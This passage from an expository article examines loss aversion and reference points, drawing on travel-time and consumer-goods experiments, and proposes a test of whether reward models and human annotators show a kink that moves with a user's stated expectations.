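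In *Humanline*, Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh (2025), two of whom had worked on KTO, focus on the training data rather than the value function. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to follow instructions. With the same type of loss, its win rate against a stronger model was 1.3 to 1.6 times as high when it learned from its own latest answers as when it learned from a fixed dataset. They attribute the gap to the way people misjudge probabilities, which prospect theory treats separately from the value function, and closed it by changing which tokens in the fixed data affect training. The explanation relies on the assumption that people misjudge the probabilities of texts in the same way as those of monetary prizes, which they make because nobody can practically measure how likely people think each possible text is.

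## How to detect a kink in choices and in a fitted reward model

If a fitted score has no kink, either the fitting removed it or the annotators' preferences never had one. To find out which, a researcher needs to know the reference point for each choice and control whether each option falls above or below it. Economists have run such experiments with travel and consumer goods, and much of their method also applies to text.

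### Minutes against money

De Borger and Fosgerau (2008), in *Discrete choices and the trade-off between money and time*, used a survey in which 2,131 Danish car drivers described a recent trip and then chose between hypothetical versions of it that differed in time and cost. De Borger and Fosgerau treated the recent trip as the reference point. Each driver made eight choices, two of each kind in the table, and the data contain 16,559 choices. The last column gives the median value of an hour implied by the choices, in Danish kroner.

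| Kind of choice | One option | Other option | Value of an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buying time | The recent trip | Faster but dearer | 8.7 |
| Two gains | Faster, same cost | Cheaper, same time | 14.6 |
| Two losses | Slower, same cost | Dearer, same time | 24.9 |
| Selling time | The recent trip | Slower but cheaper | 38.4 |

Drivers without a reference point would value an hour about equally in all four rows. Loss-averse drivers value it most when selling time and least when buying time, because buyers weigh a gain in time against a loss of money.

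The four values are enough to work out a λ for time and another for money. If value is linear on each side of the reference point, the ratio of the selling value to the buying value is the product of the two λs, and the ratio of the two-losses value to the two-gains value is the λ for time divided by the λ for money. These ratios are 4.4 and 1.7, so λ is about 2.7 for time and 1.6 for money. The model also predicts that the buying and selling values have the same geometric mean as the other two. The means are 18.3 and 19.1, which is not a statistically significant difference despite the large sample.

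That agreement is weaker support for loss aversion than it seems, because a habit of sticking with the recent trip would lower the buying value and raise the selling value by the same factor, leaving their geometric mean unchanged. The habit cannot affect the two middle rows, where neither option is the recent trip, but those rows alone show only that the λ for time is about 1.7 times the λ for money. If drivers are not gain-seeking about money, their λ for time is at least 1.7.

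De Borger and Fosgerau also gave drivers one choice in which one option was both faster and cheaper than the other, and 11.5% of the 2,062 recorded answers picked the worse option. As in the used-car example, only the error rate is informative. Drivers picked the worse option 17.0% of the time when it was the recent trip and the better option offered two gains, compared with 4.3% when the recent trip was the better option and the alternative brought two losses. The log-odds of choosing correctly are 1.6 in the first case and 3.1 in the second, about twice as high.

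Habit could explain this difference too, but not drivers' choices when neither option was the recent trip. Drivers then chose the worse option 16.3% of the time when it cost more and the better one saved time, but 8.5% of the time when it took longer and the better one saved money. This fits a larger λ for time.

### Moving the reference point

The drivers' choices were hypothetical, and De Borger and Fosgerau could not move the reference point because they could not give drivers extra time. With ordinary goods, an experimenter can change what people start with. In *A Test of the Theory of Reference-Dependent Preferences*, Bateman, Munro and colleagues (1997) compared eight ways of asking people to trade money against each of two goods. The methods differed in the reference point and in whether people answered in money or in units of the good. They included the usual questions about how much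 a person would pay for the good and how much they would accept to give it up. Participants had an incentive to answer truthfully, and the design controlled for differences in income. For both goods, the answers broadly matched what loss aversion predicts.

Researchers can disagree about what people count as a loss even when the choices involve only money and goods. Bateman, Kahneman and colleagues held opposing views on whether buyers perceive the money they spend as a loss, so they designed a later experiment together to test it, a method called adversarial collaboration. The results were broadly consistent with buyers perceiving a loss but did not settle the dispute. Annotators, too, may not treat a missing point, an unclear sentence and a curt tone as the same kind of loss.

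Ordinary preference data lacks the structure of these experiments. It doesn't record what the annotator expected, so if one answer makes five correct points and the other makes four, the pair could be two gains, two losses, or a gain and a loss. The two answers also usually differ in many other ways, and most prompts have only one pair.

### What choices show when the reference point is unknown

A researcher who infers a separate reference point for each comparison from the choices could explain almost any pattern. Suppose the steps from three correct points to four, four to five, five to six and six to seven are worth 1, 2.25, 1 and 2.25. No single reference point can produce this pattern if λ is 2.25 and value is linear on each side of the reference point. With separate reference points, the researcher can simply say that the annotator expected few points in the first and third comparisons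 and many in the second and fourth.

*Meaningful Theorems* (Blow, Crawford and Crawford, 2022) proves a general result of this kind for consumers who choose what to buy at given prices. If researchers can neither observe nor model the reference points, reference-dependent preferences can explain any set of purchases, even one that no stable ordinary preference could explain. Studies that estimate hidden reference points make testable predictions, but these come largely from the researchers' assumptions about the shape of the value function.

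Knowing the reference points is not enough either. Without further restrictions, the theory only requires consistency among choices made from exactly the same reference point, which is also required of ordinary preferences. The useful extra restriction is constant sensitivity, which means that a person's preferences among options stay the same as long as each attribute remains on the same side of its reference level. The two straight segments of the running example satisfy it.

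With both conditions in place, observed choices can contradict the theory. Blow and colleagues tested it on the working hours of New York taxi drivers, whose targets for earnings and hours can serve as reference points. For roughly half the drivers, their more flexible reference-dependent models had more predictive success than an ordinary model. This measure penalizes a model for being compatible with many possible choices, so flexibility alone does not explain the result.

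These theorems concern shoppers with budgets and no random errors, so they don't apply directly to annotators. By similar reasoning, though, a test of loss aversion in text should probably fix the reference point in advance and commit to a simple shape on either side of it.

### Can a smooth curve be loss-averse?

Some definitions of loss aversion do not require a kink. *A Theory of Reference-Dependent Utility with Dispersion and Attenuation* (Charles-Cadogan, 2026) describes choices under risk with smooth utility functions, whose slopes change gradually. It defines the strength of loss aversion as the slope at an outcome below the reference point divided by the slope at an outcome above it. This ratio is derived from the shape of the curves and the distance between the outcomes, without assuming a separate λ.

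By that definition, diminishing returns alone can look like loss aversion. Suppose an annotator with no expectations values n correct points at 5 × ln n, so the slope at n points is 5/n. A researcher who takes five points as the reference and compares the slopes at three and seven points gets a ratio of 7/3, or about 2.33. This is close to the λ of 2.25 in the running example, even though the annotator's value function has no kink at five.

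Measuring the slopes closer to five points distinguishes the two curves. At 4.5 and 5.5 points, the ratio for the logarithmic curve falls to 1.22, and it approaches 1 as the gap closes, while the ratio for the kinked curve stays at 2.25. This comparison is never conclusive, because a sufficiently sharp bend looks like a kink if we can only measure in whole steps. De Borger and Fosgerau acknowledge that their data, in which the smallest time difference was three minutes, cannot show whether value is smooth exactly at the reference point.

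Their results do suggest that curvature is not the whole explanation. In their most flexible model, loss aversion grows with the size of the change, as it would with a smooth curve. But their formula and estimates imply that drivers remain loss-averse about cost changes down to about 0.13 kroner, well below the half-krone to which the survey rounded its prices.

Whether a smooth curve counts as loss-averse depends partly on the definition of loss aversion. For a reward model, it is more useful to check whether the bend moves when people's expectations change. A bend caused by ordinary diminishing returns stays in the same place when the user asks for more.

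### A test for a reward model

The test needs answers to the used-car question with three, four, five, six and seven correct points, and two versions of the prompt. The user expects about four points in one version and about six in the other. The researcher scores every answer under both versions and calculates how much each additional point adds to the score. If the scores reproduce the running example exactly, these increases match the two middle columns. The last column shows the logarithmic curve from the previous example.

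| Step in correct points | Moving kink, four expected | Moving kink, six expected | Fixed curve, either prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three to four | 2.25 | 2.25 | 1.44 |
| Four to five | 1 | 2.25 | 1.12 |
| Five to six | 1 | 2.25 | 0.91 |
| Six to seven | 1 | 1 | 0.77 |

The informative steps are from four to five and from five to six. The same two texts appear under both prompts, so their differences in quality, length and style stay the same. If the gap more than doubles when the user expects six points, the prompt must be the cause. A fixed curve would give the same gap under both prompts, and so would a kink that comes from the subject itself, such as a car with only five important things to check.

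The outer steps, from three to four and from six to seven, are controls. Mentioning a higher number might make the user sound more demanding and so stretch every gap by the same factor. The outer steps would then grow too, whereas a moving kink would leave them unchanged.

The researcher should compare only gaps within each prompt, because a prompt-level shift could lower all the scores when the user expects six points.

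The wording of the request matters because "Give me exactly four things" would make a fifth point a mistake instead of a gain, while "I'm hoping for at least four" leaves room for extra points to be welcome. Some reward models may also favour an answer whose number of points matches the number in the prompt. That would raise the score at that number and lower the gap just after it, but it would not raise the gap for every step below the expected number. Adding an irrelevant number to the prompt, such as "I'm seeing the car in six days", would show whether the number has an effect of its own.

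If each longer list adds a less important point, the value of each added point will fall for reasons unrelated to expectations. The researcher can avoid this by changing which points appear in the shorter lists and keeping the points similar in length. A reward model usually gives the same text the same score each time, so scoring it again adds no information. The uncertainty comes from the choice of questions and wordings, so the researcher should repeat the test on many of them.

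A positive result would not rule out a smooth bend that can move. More finely graded answers, such as ones with partly correct points, could narrow the region in which the slope changes, but not to a single level.

### The same test for people

A missing kink in the score is hard to interpret without knowing whether people's choices show one. Annotators should therefore compare the same answers under the same two prompts. In the running example, they prefer five points to four 73.1% of the time when the user expects four, and 90.5% of the time when the user expects six. To distinguish these rates with 80% power at the 5% significance level, a researcher needs about 74 independent comparisons under each prompt.

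This number depends heavily on the assumptions. If 10% of labels are flipped at random, it roughly doubles, to 147. If λ is 1.5, near the lower end of the estimates for brand choice, it rises to about 363 even with no flipped labels. Measuring a difference precisely takes more data than detecting it. With 74 comparisons per prompt and an observed λ of 2.25, the 95% interval would run from about 1.2 to 4.2.

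The researcher should assign the prompts at random, so that differences in taste between annotators don't look like loss aversion. Annotators also have to adopt the expectation in the prompt as their own standard. Someone who privately expects eight points may prefer five to four just as strongly whichever number the user mentions. Asking annotators afterwards how many points they considered normal would help identify such cases.

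A change in choice rates could also mean that annotators check answers more carefully when the user expects more points. The trade-off between correct points and clarity described earlier can separate care from loss aversion. Loss-averse annotators would want more added clarity to accept four points instead of five when the user expects six points than when the user expects four. Annotators who are only more careful would want the same amount, because careful and careless annotators are indifferent at the same point.

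If the annotators' kink moves with the prompt but the score's does not, the kink was lost somewhere between the choices and the fitted model. If neither moves, the annotators may not have such a preference. If only the score's kink moves, that suggests it came from another source, such as the underlying language model or a training loss that gives some pairs a larger margin. These conclusions are most reliable when the people tested resemble the original annotators and follow the same instructions.

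A researcher who can train the model should also relabel the training pairs using a known rule, with λ = 2.25 and a reference point stated in the prompt, and fit a reward model to those labels. If that model fails the test, the network cannot represent the kink or the data cannot reveal it. The same failure with human labels would then be little evidence about whether people's choices have a kink.

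### What researchers have measured in reward models

The closest existing study is *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025). It used ten open reward models to score every token in each model's vocabulary as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" A token is a word or fragment of text that the model processes as a unit, and the vocabularies held about 128,000 or 256,000 of them. The study then compared the scores with published ratings of how positive or negative words are, on a scale from −5 to 5.

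In eight of the ten models, the score rose more steeply with sentiment among positive words than among negative ones. The difference was statistically significant across the models. With "best" in place of "greatest", nine models had the same pattern. When the question asked for the worst thing ever, the slope was on average steeper among negative words, although only five models showed this individually.

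Zero sentiment is a doubtful reference point for the first two results, which would show the opposite of loss aversion if it were one. Any negative word is a poor answer to "What is the greatest thing ever?", so there is little reason for a reward model to score "bad" and "awful" differently. That distinction becomes relevant when the question is about the worst thing. The steps on the sentiment scale may also change size at zero, which could create a kink by itself.

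The study shows that the wording of a prompt can change how steeply a score changes with a measured attribute, which the proposed test requires. But Christian and colleagues did not state an expectation and then change it, and the boundary between positive and negative words stayed at zero throughout. They suggest that asking annotators which response is better, rather than which is worse, may make reward models less sensitive to differences among harmful answers, but they did not test this by training models on the two kinds of question.

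They also found that common words tended to score higher, so the answers in a test should use similarly familiar words. The reward models' rankings depended partly on the language models they were built from, so an asymmetry in a reward model could have existed before it was trained on preference data.

Language models themselves respond differently to gains and losses, though not consistently. *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (2026) reports the classic framing effect, in which people or models take more risks when the same outcomes are described as losses. Without access to extra information, all six models chose the safe option less often under loss wording, by 27 to 79 percentage points. In *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (2026), switching between gain and loss wording changed seven models' recommendations in 32% of cases.

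Other studies got different results. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) estimated a λ of about 1 for Qwen3 reasoning models choosing among gambles with equal chances of a gain and a loss. Eight of the nine models in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) rated gains as feeling stronger than equal losses. None of these studies tested a reward model, and changing the wording differs from changing the reference point. Still, their disagreement makes it risky to guess whether a reward model will weight losses or gains more heavily, so the test is worth running on a model before and after preference training.

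An effect can also show up in a model's underlying numbers but not in its final choice. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) tested a decision model called Jev, which chose the certain option in nearly every trial, whether the outcomes were described as gains or losses. However, the probabilities it returned changed strongly with the wording. A researcher who recorded only which answer a reward model ranked first could similarly miss a kink, because the seven-point answer ranks first in every column of the table above.

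As of December 2026, no published study appears to have run the full test on a reward model, which would vary the stated expectations and have human annotators judge the same answers. Testing the model would take little compute. Thirty questions with two prompts and five answers each require 300 scores per model, while Christian and colleagues computed more than 100,000 for a single question. Collecting the human judgments would take more work, but at 74 comparisons per prompt, the dataset would still be far smaller than an ordinary preference dataset.
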